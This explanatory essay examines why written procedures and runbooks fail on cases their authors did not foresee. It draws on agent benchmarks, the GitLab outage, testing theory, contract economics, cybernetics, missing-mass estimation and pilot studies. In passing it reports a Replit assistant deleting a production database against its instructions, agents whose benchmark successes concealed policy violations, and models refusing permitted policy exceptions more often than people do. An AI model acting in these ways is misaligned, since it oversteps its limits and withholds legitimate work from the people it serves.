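# Why AI models do well on written procedures and fail on cases the procedures did not foresee

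## What does it mean for a procedure to miss a case?

A procedure is a written set of steps and conditions for doing a job. Pilots use checklists, laboratories use standard operating procedures, and engineers who keep websites running use runbooks. AI models can now write and carry out such procedures. They often do both successfully while events go as expected, then fail when something happens that the procedure's author did not foresee.

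Language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. On its own, a language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when software turns some of that text into actions. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the request and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the work is done or a limit stops it. The software developer Simon Willison similarly defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Because an agent reads the result of each action, it can in principle detect that a step went wrong and try something else, whereas an ordinary script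 can do that only if its programmer wrote a branch for that case.

Organisations had settled views on procedures long before agents existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2001) defines a standard operating procedure as written instructions for "a routine or repetitive activity", and warns that a checklist is only part of one. The full document also covers hazards, the qualifications a worker needs, and checks on the quality of the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a runbook in *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* (2023) as a documented process for achieving a specific outcome. It recommends including guidance on errors, exceptions and escalation, which means handing a decision to a person or system with more authority. So a good procedure covers some problems, but only those its author foresaw. Another AWS guide, *Operate*, reserves runbooks for "well-understood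 events" and recommends separate documents, called playbooks, for investigating problems. It also advises teams to identify people with the authority to decide what to do when nobody has worked out a response before.

A model can "do well" on a procedure by writing steps that experts approve, or by carrying steps out correctly when conditions are as described. EPA treats the two separately for human authors. It says that experienced colleagues should review a draft, and that it helps if someone other than the writer also tries it out. Execution is easier to score by machine. *SOP-Bench* (2025) scores it with more than 2,000 tasks, based on procedures that human experts wrote for 12 business domains, including healthcare, logistics and finance. Each task has working tools and a known correct output. Neither kind of success shows what happens when conditions change, because a runbook can satisfy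 every reviewer and work in a hundred trial runs but still contain nothing useful for the next incident.

### Four ways to miss

Consider an invented example. An online shop keeps its orders in a database, the database fails one night, and an agent has the job of restoring it from a five-step runbook:

1. Confirm the alert.
2. Stop writes, so that no program changes the data during the repair.
3. Find the latest backup.
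4. Restore it.
5. Resume writes.

The arrangement is realistic. A post on Microsoft's community site describes a setup in which the company's operations agent, Azure SRE Agent, follows a plain-text runbook of diagnostic steps and then emails the evidence. Customers can choose how much freedom the agent has, from making recommendations that a person reviews to responding fully automatically.

The failures below also have real counterparts, many from a single night in January 2017, when GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost its main database and went offline for about 18 hours. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) is unusually frank about what went wrong. Human engineers were doing the work, without any AI.

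Sometimes no step covers the case. The shop's agent reaches step 3 and finds no backup. Step 4 needs one, and the runbook has no instructions for a missing backup, so the agent has to stop or improvise. GitLab's engineers were in this position when they found the storage location for their daily backups empty. They fell back on a snapshot that a colleague had made about six hours earlier for an unrelated test.

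Cases that the procedure does cover can also arrive together or at a new scale. If two of the shop's databases fail at once, two restores that are each correct alone fill the only spare disk. If the database has grown to fifty times its old size, a restore that used to stop sales for ten minutes now stops them for more than eight hours. The trouble at GitLab began with such a combination. A wave of spam coincided with a background job that was deleting the account of an employee whom a troll had reported for abuse. The combined load broke replication, the process that keeps a standby copy of the database up to date.

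In other incidents the procedure covers the case, but nobody recognises it. Suppose the shop's runbook has an extra instruction to use the previous backup if the latest one is damaged. The backup program then runs out of space halfway through, saves half the orders and logs a success. The agent finds the success message, restores half a database and resumes writes. It doesn't follow the extra instruction because it has seen no sign of damage. The truncated backup is an implicit fault, a failure that looks like success, whereas an explicit fault produces a visible signal such as an error message or a timeout. GitLab's daily backups had been failing because the backup program was an older version than the database. The system sent warning emails, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication, so the engineers had no sign of a problem until they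 needed the backups.

Finally, a rule can apply exactly as written and give a bad result. For example, a faulty update scrambles forty of the shop's orders and brings the database down. The latest backup is intact and 23 hours old. The runbook's conditions are all met and its steps all work, but restoring the backup erases 23 hours of orders to repair forty rows. Someone who understood the runbook's purpose would try to copy back only those forty rows. At GitLab, restarting replication required the engineers to empty the data directory on the standby server. That was the correct step, but it also removed the copy they could otherwise have switched to when the main server lost its data soon afterwards.

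All of these are unanticipated cases, meaning situations for which the procedure's author wrote no suitable instruction. In the last example an instruction existed, but it was a poor one for the circumstances. The term overlaps with "edge case", a rare situation at or beyond the limits of what the author had in mind, but a careful author may well have foreseen an edge case and written a good step for it. Each miss also involves an assumption that the plan depends on and often leaves unstated: that a backup exists, that databases fail one at a time, that a success message is accurate, that losing a day of data is acceptable. Nobody can list all such assumptions in advance, because a document is finite and the range of situations it has to cover is open-ended.

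### When the procedure was right

In a fifth kind of failure, the procedure was right but the agent did not follow it. It may have skipped step 2, for example, or resumed writes before the restore had finished. From outside, this can look the same as the other failures. EPA says of people that "the best written SOPs will fail if they are not followed". The deletion at the centre of the GitLab outage was a failure of this kind. An engineer meant to empty the data directory on the standby server but ran the command on the main one, and stopped it within a second or two, after it had removed around 300 GB. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI example, in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

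Models fail to follow procedures often enough to distort test scores. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined agents' work on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which the agent must apply a company's written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes concealed a violation of procedure. The models included GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations mostly concerned the policy, while GPT-5's also involved execution and the user's intent. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because Cao and colleagues also found contradictory scoring in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 original airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

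*MANTRA* (2026) turns procedural manuals into rules that a program can check, such as "call this tool" or "do this before that". Six models attempted 285 tasks five times each, and none reached very high compliance. Of the 10,895 checks they failed, 76% were omissions, in which the agent either never made a required call with the right details or left out an action that an ordering rule depended on.

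The two kinds of failure need different fixes. Stricter obedience would have helped the agent that skipped step 2. It would not have helped the agent with no backup, and it would have made the loss certain for the agent with the 23-hour-old backup. A single line of text can determine which kind of failure occurred. If the shop's runbook includes the instruction "compare the backup's size with yesterday's" and the agent ignores it, the agent failed to follow the procedure when the backup was truncated. The procedure missed the case if the runbook has no such line. The damaged database looks the same either way, so an investigator needs both the runbook and a record of the agent's actions to tell which happened.

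### How the mix of cases sets the failure rate

These misses matter more when the missed cases are more frequent, and that frequency can change even if nobody changes the runbook or the agent. Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases used to build or test a system and the mix it meets in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a difference in the joint probability distribution of inputs X and correct outputs Y between the training domain and the test domain.

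*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that suits procedures well. It treats all the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions. Each domain d has a fixed distribution P_d and a weight q_d, and the overall distribution is the sum of q_d × P_d. A shift changes only the weights. A domain's weight may rise from zero, as when a hospital that supplied no training data starts using the system, or familiar domains may appear in new proportions. The weights matter because accuracy differs between domains. In one example, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa, so its overall accuracy depended on the share of images from each region.

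With just two domains, expected cases and unexpected ones, the arithmetic is short. Let q be the share of unexpected cases:

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × failure rate on expected cases + q × failure rate on unexpected cases

Suppose the shop's agent fails on 2% of expected cases and 50% of unexpected ones. If 1% of incidents are unexpected, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 2.5%. If that share rises to 10%, the rate is 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 50%, or 6.8%.

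| Share of unexpected cases (q) | Overall failure rate | Share of all failures that come from unexpected cases | Result of a test with expected cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2.5% | about 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 6.8% | about 74% | 2% |

The last column stays the same because q is zero in a test set with only expected cases. The second term of the formula is then zero, so the test result is 2% whatever happens outside the test. Many evaluations of agents come close to this. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) object that most of them assume a "clean interface", with stable rules, reliable tools and one explicit goal. Drawing test cases at random from real incidents is better but can still mislead. At q = 1%, a random sample of 100 incidents has about a 37% chance of including no unexpected cases.

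The formula also shows roughly which improvement would reduce total failures more. At q = 1%, halving the failure rate on expected cases lowers the total from about 2.5% to 1.5%, while halving the rate on unexpected cases lowers it to about 2.2%. At q = 10%, halving the rate on unexpected cases helps more, giving a total of 4.3% compared with 5.9% for halving the rate on expected cases.

The model simplifies by treating the unexpected cases as a single group with a stable failure rate. The 50% would be an average over missing backups, simultaneous failures and much else, and a new kind of surprise could have any failure rate. A shift also doesn't always do damage. If the agent failed equally often on both groups, q would make no difference, and Koh and colleagues did find real shifts that barely affected accuracy. They left those out of their benchmark, so it can't be used to estimate how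 often shifts are harmless. Still, it is a familiar observation that AI models can perform well overall but poorly on rare subgroups. *Change is Hard* (2023), which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and health records, starts from it.

Failure rates also don't measure how much harm each failure does. Rabanser and colleagues borrow a standard measure of risk from safety engineering, the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They keep it out of their overall reliability score so that an average cannot hide a rare disaster. Suppose a failure on one of the shop's unexpected cases does ten times as much harm as a failure on an ordinary one. At q = 1%, a thousand incidents produce about 20 failures on ordinary cases and 5 on unexpected ones, and those 5 account for about 72% of the harm.

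Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its approach to running large computer systems, gives some reason to expect a difference in that direction. It estimates that engineers with a written playbook restore service roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvise, but adds that no playbook replaces people who can think on the fly. The estimate comes from experience with human staff, and Google gives no data for it. But when the playbook misses a case, the team has to improvise, and improvised repairs can be slow. At GitLab, the only recent copy of the data was on a test system with slow disks, and moving it back took around 18 hours.

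## Why can no procedure cover every case?

After an outage, engineers usually add steps to the runbook for whatever went wrong. The new steps help if the same thing happens again, but no number of additions makes the runbook complete. People working on software testing, logic, economics and control theory all ran into this limit and found different reasons for it.

### Combinations

Suppose the online shop's engineers list 20 yes/no conditions that could affect a database repair, such as whether the latest backup is intact, whether the spare disk has room and whether a sale is running. Each condition doubles the number of possible situations, so 20 conditions give 2^20, or 1,048,576 situations. An engineer who wrote one instruction a minute, eight hours a day with no days off, would need about six years to write one for each situation.

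Most of those instructions would be repeats. If the right response to a full disk is the same whatever else is true, a single instruction covers half of all the situations. Conditions that interact are harder to cover. Suppose the agent's runbook has one instruction to use the previous backup if the latest one is damaged, and another to delete old backups if the disk is full. Each is sensible alone, but when both conditions hold, following the second can delete the backup the agent needs to follow the first.

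Checking every pair of conditions for interactions takes far fewer tests than checking every combination. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair can take four values (yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes and no/no), which makes 760 cases to cover. Each test sets all 20 conditions, so it covers 190 of these cases, and eight well-chosen tests cover them all. In the first test, every condition is "no", which covers every no/no case. In the other seven, each condition is "yes" exactly four times, and no two conditions are "yes" in the same four tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 20 conditions. Any two conditions are both "yes" in at least one test, because two groups of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Each is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no", because their groups differ.

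This method, pairwise testing, is enough if every failure depends on at most two conditions, which is often nearly true. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, summarises studies in which one or two factors caused most software failures, and six or fewer caused all or nearly all of them. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that roughly 40% of failures in one web server had a single cause, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% needed two factors. In total, almost 90% needed three or fewer. But the share of faults that pairwise testing could find varies between programs, from 50% to 97% according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, which also describes an error in a medical device that appeared only when four values coincided.

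For stronger assurance, NIST suggests covering all combinations of four to six factors. The shop's 20 conditions have 77,520 four-way combinations of values and 2,480,640 six-way ones. Covering them takes far fewer tests than that, because each test includes 4,845 four-way combinations and 38,760 six-way ones. In several studies, tests with this level of coverage found every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

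These results come from software, and emergencies in a whole organisation may involve more factors at once. Whatever tests they choose, testers can also only combine conditions that somebody has listed. GitLab's engineers could have tested every six-way combination on a list of database conditions and still lost their backups if the list did not include a mail server rejecting the warnings.

### Preconditions nobody lists

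A list of the conditions a rule depends on has no natural end. *Circumscription*, McCarthy's 1980 paper on common-sense reasoning, calls this the qualification problem and illustrates it with a rule for crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. A writer can keep adding such conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and a reader will still be able to think of another.

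McCarthy illustrated the point with a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two. An "inventive dunce" suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, because the puzzle doesn't rule one out. When the questioner rules out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Shown the intended solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. These objections are silly, but neither contradicts the puzzle's text.

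McCarthy's remedy was a formal rule for jumping to conclusions. A program using the rule assumes that the only obstacles are those its facts imply. If its facts don't imply that the oars are missing, it concludes that the boat is usable and plans to row. If it later receives information that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise to a valid argument never invalidates it. Logicians therefore call the program's reasoning non-monotonic.

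People read procedures in much this way. They take "Restore the backup" to mean "restore the backup unless something prevents it", and a competent engineer goes ahead until there is a sign of trouble. This keeps the runbook short, but it relies on the reader to notice the sign. McCarthy also pointed out that the solver of a river-crossing puzzle can safely assume that nothing unmentioned, such as a sea monster, will interfere, because convention guarantees it. At a real river, the same assumption is only a hypothesis. This difference matters for testing because a benchmark with fixed rules and reliable tools is closer to the puzzle.

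McCarthy argued against having the writer assign a probability to each obstacle and leave out the unlikely ones. He said that people normally settle on the ordinary reading of a situation before they think of bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to.

Language models avoid part of the difficulty because they learn a great deal of common sense from text, without anyone having to express it in logical sentences. They can easily suggest, for example, that a boat's oars might be missing. But whoever writes the runbook, someone can always raise another objection that it doesn't cover.

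### The cost of one more clause

Even an obstacle that somebody has thought of may not be worth writing down. Economists have studied what is worth writing into contracts, which, like procedures, specify in advance what people will do. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people try to act rationally but have limited ability to do so, and concludes that "all complex contracts are incomplete".

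Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, modelled contracts in which planning for a contingency costs money, so a clause is worth including only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose it costs the shop $600 to write, test and maintain an instruction that would save $20,000 if the case arose. The instruction pays for itself only if the chance of the case is above 3%. Now imagine 500 cases that each have a 0.1% chance. Covering them all would cost $300,000 for an expected saving of $10,000, so a sensible manager covers none. Yet if the cases are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will happen, so an organisation that judges every clause correctly can still meet cases it chose to leave out.

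This argument is weaker now that AI models make clauses much easier to draft, but somebody still has to check the drafts, and whoever is on duty has to find the right clause when a case comes up. Rasmusen (2001) argues in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs* that the cost of reading clauses matters as much as the cost of writing them. It takes experiments to find out whether longer procedures also make agents perform worse. Thinking of the cases takes effort too, and Tirole (2008) argues in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* that this effort is one reason people stop early and rely on rules of thumb.

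*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) describes another problem, which would remain even if contracts were easy to write. The value of a future trade may depend on prices, exchange rates, strikes or a war in the Middle East. The parties can foresee and define some of these factors, but not all. Even if they could list every factor, they might not know how each would affect their own costs and benefits until they had worked together for a while. The shop has the same difficulty with a new database. Its engineers may foresee that traffic will double during a sale, but not know whether that will slow the restore by a minute or a day.

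Cost and limited foresight still can't explain every gap. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) note that few contracts in 2020 had clauses about a pandemic. They knew of no evidence of a rush to add such clauses afterwards, although a pandemic is now easy to imagine and not that hard to define. They suggest that a clause for one case can make other cases harder to settle. In their model, a buyer sometimes needs an extra component. If the contract fixes terms for some of those occasions, each side may treat whichever agreed outcome suits it better as the fair starting point on other occasions. The two sides then disagree, and a side that feels cheated does worse work, so both can be better off without the clause. A runbook doesn't involve bargaining, so the model doesn't carry over directly. But it's plausible that readers would apply a detailed instruction for one kind of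 failure to a case that only looks similar.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, dispute how much unforeseen events matter. They argue that people who can't describe future events can still write an optimal contract if they can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses. Maskin, in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, adds that the result doesn't make such a contract as good as one that covers every contingency, because contracts have gaps for other reasons too. The shop can likewise plan for losses without listing their causes. A manager who knows what an hour of downtime costs can decide how much to spend on a standby server without knowing what will make the main one fail. But the manager still needs a fair idea of the possible losses, and someone has to work out what to do when the event happens.

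### Enough different responses

Control theory focuses on how many actions a controller can take, rather than how many situations it may face. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) explains this with a game. Player D, who represents disturbances, chooses a row of a table. Player R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

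| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win here, but needs a different move for each row. Suppose instead that the table has nine rows and only three columns, and no letter appears twice in a column. To get the same outcome in a new row, R has to use a new column, and after three rows there are none left. The fourth row therefore produces a second outcome, and the nine rows together produce at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. In general, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c different outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It follows from how letters can fit in a table, so better hardware or a smarter model can't change it.

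If the shop's database can fail in 12 ways that each need a different repair, and the runbook has only four repairs, an agent can fix at most four of those kinds of failure, however faithfully it follows the runbook.

A controller can need fewer responses than there are disturbances, though people often take the law to require one for each. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only raise or lower its rate of random movement but still finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment. Ashby covered such cases too. If one response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(k × c). With four repairs that each fix three kinds of failure, the shop could in principle handle all 12. Similarly, restarting a server clears many faults that have nothing else in common, as does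 switching to a standby copy. A procedure therefore needs separate responses only for disturbances that a shared response can't handle.

The regulator (R) also needs information about what the disturbance (D) has done. Ashby proved that a regulator can't block more variety than it can receive information about. The truncated backup produced the same success message as a good backup, so a regulator relying on that message couldn't tell them apart.

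In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) applies the law to agents that respond to outages. Their complexity could let them handle many different states of a system, but it also makes the whole arrangement harder for people to understand. Hochstein expects a serious incident in which agents fail to fix a problem and make it worse, leaving engineers to sort out both the original problem and what the agents did. This forecast draws on earlier accidents with complex automation, including the loss of Air France flight 447.

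### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can list all the cases a procedure doesn't cover, but an incident log gives a good idea of how often they will occur. This is called the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind never seen before.

Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation*, introduces the problem with garden birds. Someone logs the first thousand birds they see, and 58 are blackbirds, which suggests a 58 in 1,000 chance that the next bird will be a blackbird. If every species on the list gets its exact share, the shares add up to 100% and leave no chance for a nightingale that visits the garden but hasn't appeared yet.

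Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gave a simple estimate of what to leave over, and credited the central idea to Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases seen

The Good-Turing estimate can be understood by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the others. It doesn't if that kind occurred exactly once, so the share of such incidents shows how often an incident would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) describes the estimate as perhaps the most used of its type, with applications from ecology to language modelling.

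Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 past incidents, and 60 kinds of incident occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident is of a new kind is 60 ÷ 1,000, or about 6%. At 50 incidents a month, the shop should expect about three new kinds a month, and only about one month in 22 without any. The count of 60 is partly luck. Good's approximation for its variance gives a standard deviation of about eight, which suggests a range of roughly 4.5% to 7.5% for that chance.

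If the runbook has a good instruction for every kind of case in the log and for no new kind, the missing mass equals q, the share of unexpected cases in the earlier formula. With the failure rates used there, 2% on expected cases and 50% on unexpected ones, a q of 6% gives an overall failure rate of about 4.9%. In practice, engineers may never have written instructions for some kinds in the log, which makes q larger, and an old instruction may happen to suit a new kind, which makes q smaller.

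The estimate breaks down when no kind has occurred exactly once, because it then gives zero, and a short log is too little evidence for that. A different calculation is useful when a procedure has had n trials without a miss. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably plausible given the record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or one or two misses a month at the shop. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials. The calculation also assumes that every miss is recorded, but a restore that silently loses half the orders may be logged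 as a success.

### Why the last few per cent take so long

More experience reduces the missing mass, but how fast depends on how common the rare kinds of incident are. If the kinds are ranked from most common to rarest and each is half as common as the one before, the rare ones quickly become negligible, and doubling the number of cases roughly halves the missing mass.

Progress is slower with a heavy tail, where many rare kinds together make up a noticeable share of cases. Suppose the k-th most common kind has frequency c/k², where c is a constant. After n cases, the log will contain most of the kinds whose expected count, n × c/k², is at least 1. These are the kinds up to a rank K of about √(cn). The kinds beyond that rank have a total probability of about c/K, which is √(c/n). The missing mass therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

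If the shop's incidents follow this pattern, its 6% would fall as follows:

| Incidents in the log | Time at 50 a month | Missing mass | New kinds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 20 months | 6% | 3 |
| 4,000 | about 7 years | 3% | 1.5 |
| 16,000 | about 27 years | 1.5% | 0.75 |

The 1/k² pattern is only an illustration, and the shop would have to check its own log. Projecting far ahead from a small log is also risky. Good and Toulmin's *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage* gives a method for predicting what a second sample will contain. When the second sample is more than twice the size of the first, the prediction generally becomes too variable to use without a correction, and the correction only partly helps.

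### When the estimates fail

The Good-Turing estimate depends on the cases being independent. Suppose the shop's 1,000 records came from 250 separate faults, each of which set off four identical alerts. Every kind would then appear at least four times, so the estimate would be zero, even if half of the faults were of kinds that had never occurred before. Merging alerts that share a cause fixes this, but only if someone knows which alerts those are.

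The estimates also need an agreed way of sorting cases into kinds. If the shop files everything under "database problem", it will never see a new kind. If it records every detail, each incident is unique and the missing mass is 100%. For a runbook, it is sensible to treat two incidents as the same kind when the same written response would be right for both. Someone has to judge this after the repair, because two failures that look identical in an alert can need different treatment.

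The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the world stays stable. If the shop moves to a different database product, its 6% estimate describes the old system, and most of the next month's incidents could be new. This is a distribution shift in which a domain's weight rises from zero. A run of clean trials also loses its value after such a change. The engineers can start a new log after each major change, but the smaller log gives a less certain estimate, and at 50 incidents a month it takes 20 months to collect another thousand. Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for cases that the defenders haven't covered, so past frequencies are little help in predicting what they will choose.

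### "Otherwise, use judgment"

A writer can easily make any procedure complete on paper by adding a last line, such as "in any other case, use judgment", so that every possible situation has an instruction. Similarly, Tirole (1999) notes that public agencies work under very loose objectives, such as the US State Department's task of "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States".

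McCarthy considered a clause of this type for the rowboat. Taken literally, "a tool can be used unless something prevents it" means only that a tool can be used unless it can't, but McCarthy thought it had some value because it prompts the reader to plan on using the tool. "Use judgment" is similarly useful because it permits the reader to depart from the steps, which may matter a great deal to someone who is afraid of blame. But it doesn't specify what to do instead. The person or model that takes over has to work that out, and Ashby's limit applies to them as it did to the runbook. They need enough different responses, and enough information to choose between them.

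The word "otherwise" also causes trouble, because the agent reaches the runbook's last line only if it detects that the earlier instructions don't cover the case. The shop's agent can detect this when it finds no backup. When the backup is truncated, the agent treats the case as ordinary and never reaches the last line. The same happens when the backup is 23 hours old, because all of the runbook's conditions hold. To help in those cases, the clause would have to require judgment at every step, including the steps that seem to fit. The reader would then have to decide each time whether to follow the runbook, which gives up much of the consistency that people write procedures to get.

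Williamson treats adaptation as the main purpose of economic organisation. He argues that when two parties depend heavily on each other and large disturbances are likely, putting both under one management is better than relying on a contract between them. Managers can settle what a contract would leave open, but only if they have the knowledge and authority to decide and are willing to do so. AI models may lack that willingness. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026), which connects the problem to incomplete contracts, found that models including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally refused exceptions to a policy more often than people did.

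## Do trained people also fail when the checklist does not fit?

Airline pilots are a good test of whether training and judgment can make up for gaps in a procedure. They practise emergencies in simulators, carry a handbook of checklists for when something breaks, and may depart from the rules when safety requires it. They usually land safely, but they perform much worse when an emergency differs from the ones they have practised.

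### What pilots reported

Burian and Barshi (2003), in *Emergency and abnormal situations*, searched for reports that pilots had filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary US scheme, between January 1999 and July 2000. They found slightly more than 250, of which 107 concerned a real emergency or abnormal situation. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005), in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a NASA memorandum, then separated "textbook" emergencies from the rest. Textbook emergencies generally involve one malfunction that pilots practise a great deal and that has a good checklist.

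| Type of emergency | Handled well | Not handled well | Share handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 19 | 3 | 86% |
| Other | 6 | 79 | 7% |

These percentages describe the 107 reports, not flying in general. Pilots tend to file reports when something has gone badly, and nobody checks their accounts. The categories also overlap, because a report counted as "not handled well" if there was a problem with the crew's materials, even if the crew responded sensibly. A bad checklist could therefore put a report in both the "other" row and the "not handled well" column. Many of the "other" emergencies also involved several failures at once, which would be harder to manage with any checklist.

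The reports are better evidence of how checklists fail to fit a situation. One crew lost hydraulic pressure while taxiing and used the hydraulic-failure checklist, which was written only for flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. Another pilot pointed out that the Boeing 757's smoke checklist tells the crew to turn off two fans. This is harmless in flight, but on the ground one of those fans is the equipment's main source of cooling, so a crew that follows the checklist correctly can overheat the equipment. A third crew's landing gear would not retract, and they had no checklist for the problem.

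Burian and colleagues point out that a handbook with a checklist for every situation would be too large to search in an emergency. Crews can also run out of time to read. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The crew landed 13 minutes later and estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists, mostly from memory. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022), Hancock, Cruit and colleagues expect checklists to leave more situations uncovered as advanced aircraft gain more possible states.

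### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Simulator tests can separate the effect of surprise from the difficulty of the emergency, which incident reports can't do. Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots on three events that pilots regularly practise: an engine failure on take-off, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. All 18 responded correctly when the events came as they do in training. They often struggled or made critical errors when the same events came in unfamiliar circumstances, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

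The pilots knew the right response in both cases, but the situation in which they had to recognise that it was needed had changed. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, notes that responses also varied more between pilots and some pilots could not tell what kind of event they were facing. Kinney criticises the design because the second pilot in the cockpit, who was working with the experimenters, acted only on request, whereas real crews solve problems together. This could have lowered performance overall, but it presumably applied to the routine events too.

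In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) measured the difference more precisely. Twenty airline pilots faced the same stall twice, once after a warning and once by surprise. To create the surprise, the experimenters told the pilots that the session had moved on to a study of sensory illusions, then asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began.

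| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 pilots | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Reacted promptly to stall warnings and avoided further ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Adjusted the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

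All 20 pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Some of the delay must come from the sickness question, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. They had also practised only briefly, and Landman and colleagues can't rule out that fuller training would have protected them. An earlier experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, which Kinney describes, gives some reason to doubt that it would. Pilots in that experiment practised stall recovery until they were proficient, yet only 22% applied the correct procedure when a stall surprised them.

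People may respond more slowly than this in real emergencies. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 1* reports that pilots tend to react faster in simulators, and that they took 6.5 seconds on average to respond in eight real rejected take-offs.

More flying hours don't seem to solve the problem. McKinney and Davis, whose work Kinney also reviews, studied US Air Force accident reports and found that experience improved pilots' performance in emergencies they had practised in full, but not in emergencies with a new element. Kinney's own simulator experiments found no significant difference among university students, less experienced pilots and commercial pilots. The kind of experience may matter more. In a small study that the Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2023, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings, although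 people who become test pilots may differ in other ways.

Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots get plenty of practice in responding to emergencies but too little in recognising them. The mix of exercises can also mislead pilots about what to expect, because there is a distribution shift between the simulator and the runway. Pilots rehearse engine failures on take-off, but Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* found that more than 96% of the high-speed rejected take-offs in US records had some other cause.

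### Protecting functions without naming the event

The nuclear industry changed its procedures after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They also saw water rising in a tank connected to the reactor, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted.

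Plants at the time had event-based procedures, so operators had to decide which accident was happening, such as a coolant leak or a broken steam pipe, and open the procedure for it. If the diagnosis was wrong, they could carry out every step correctly and still make matters worse. If two accidents happened together, or if nobody had listed the accident, they had no suitable procedure.

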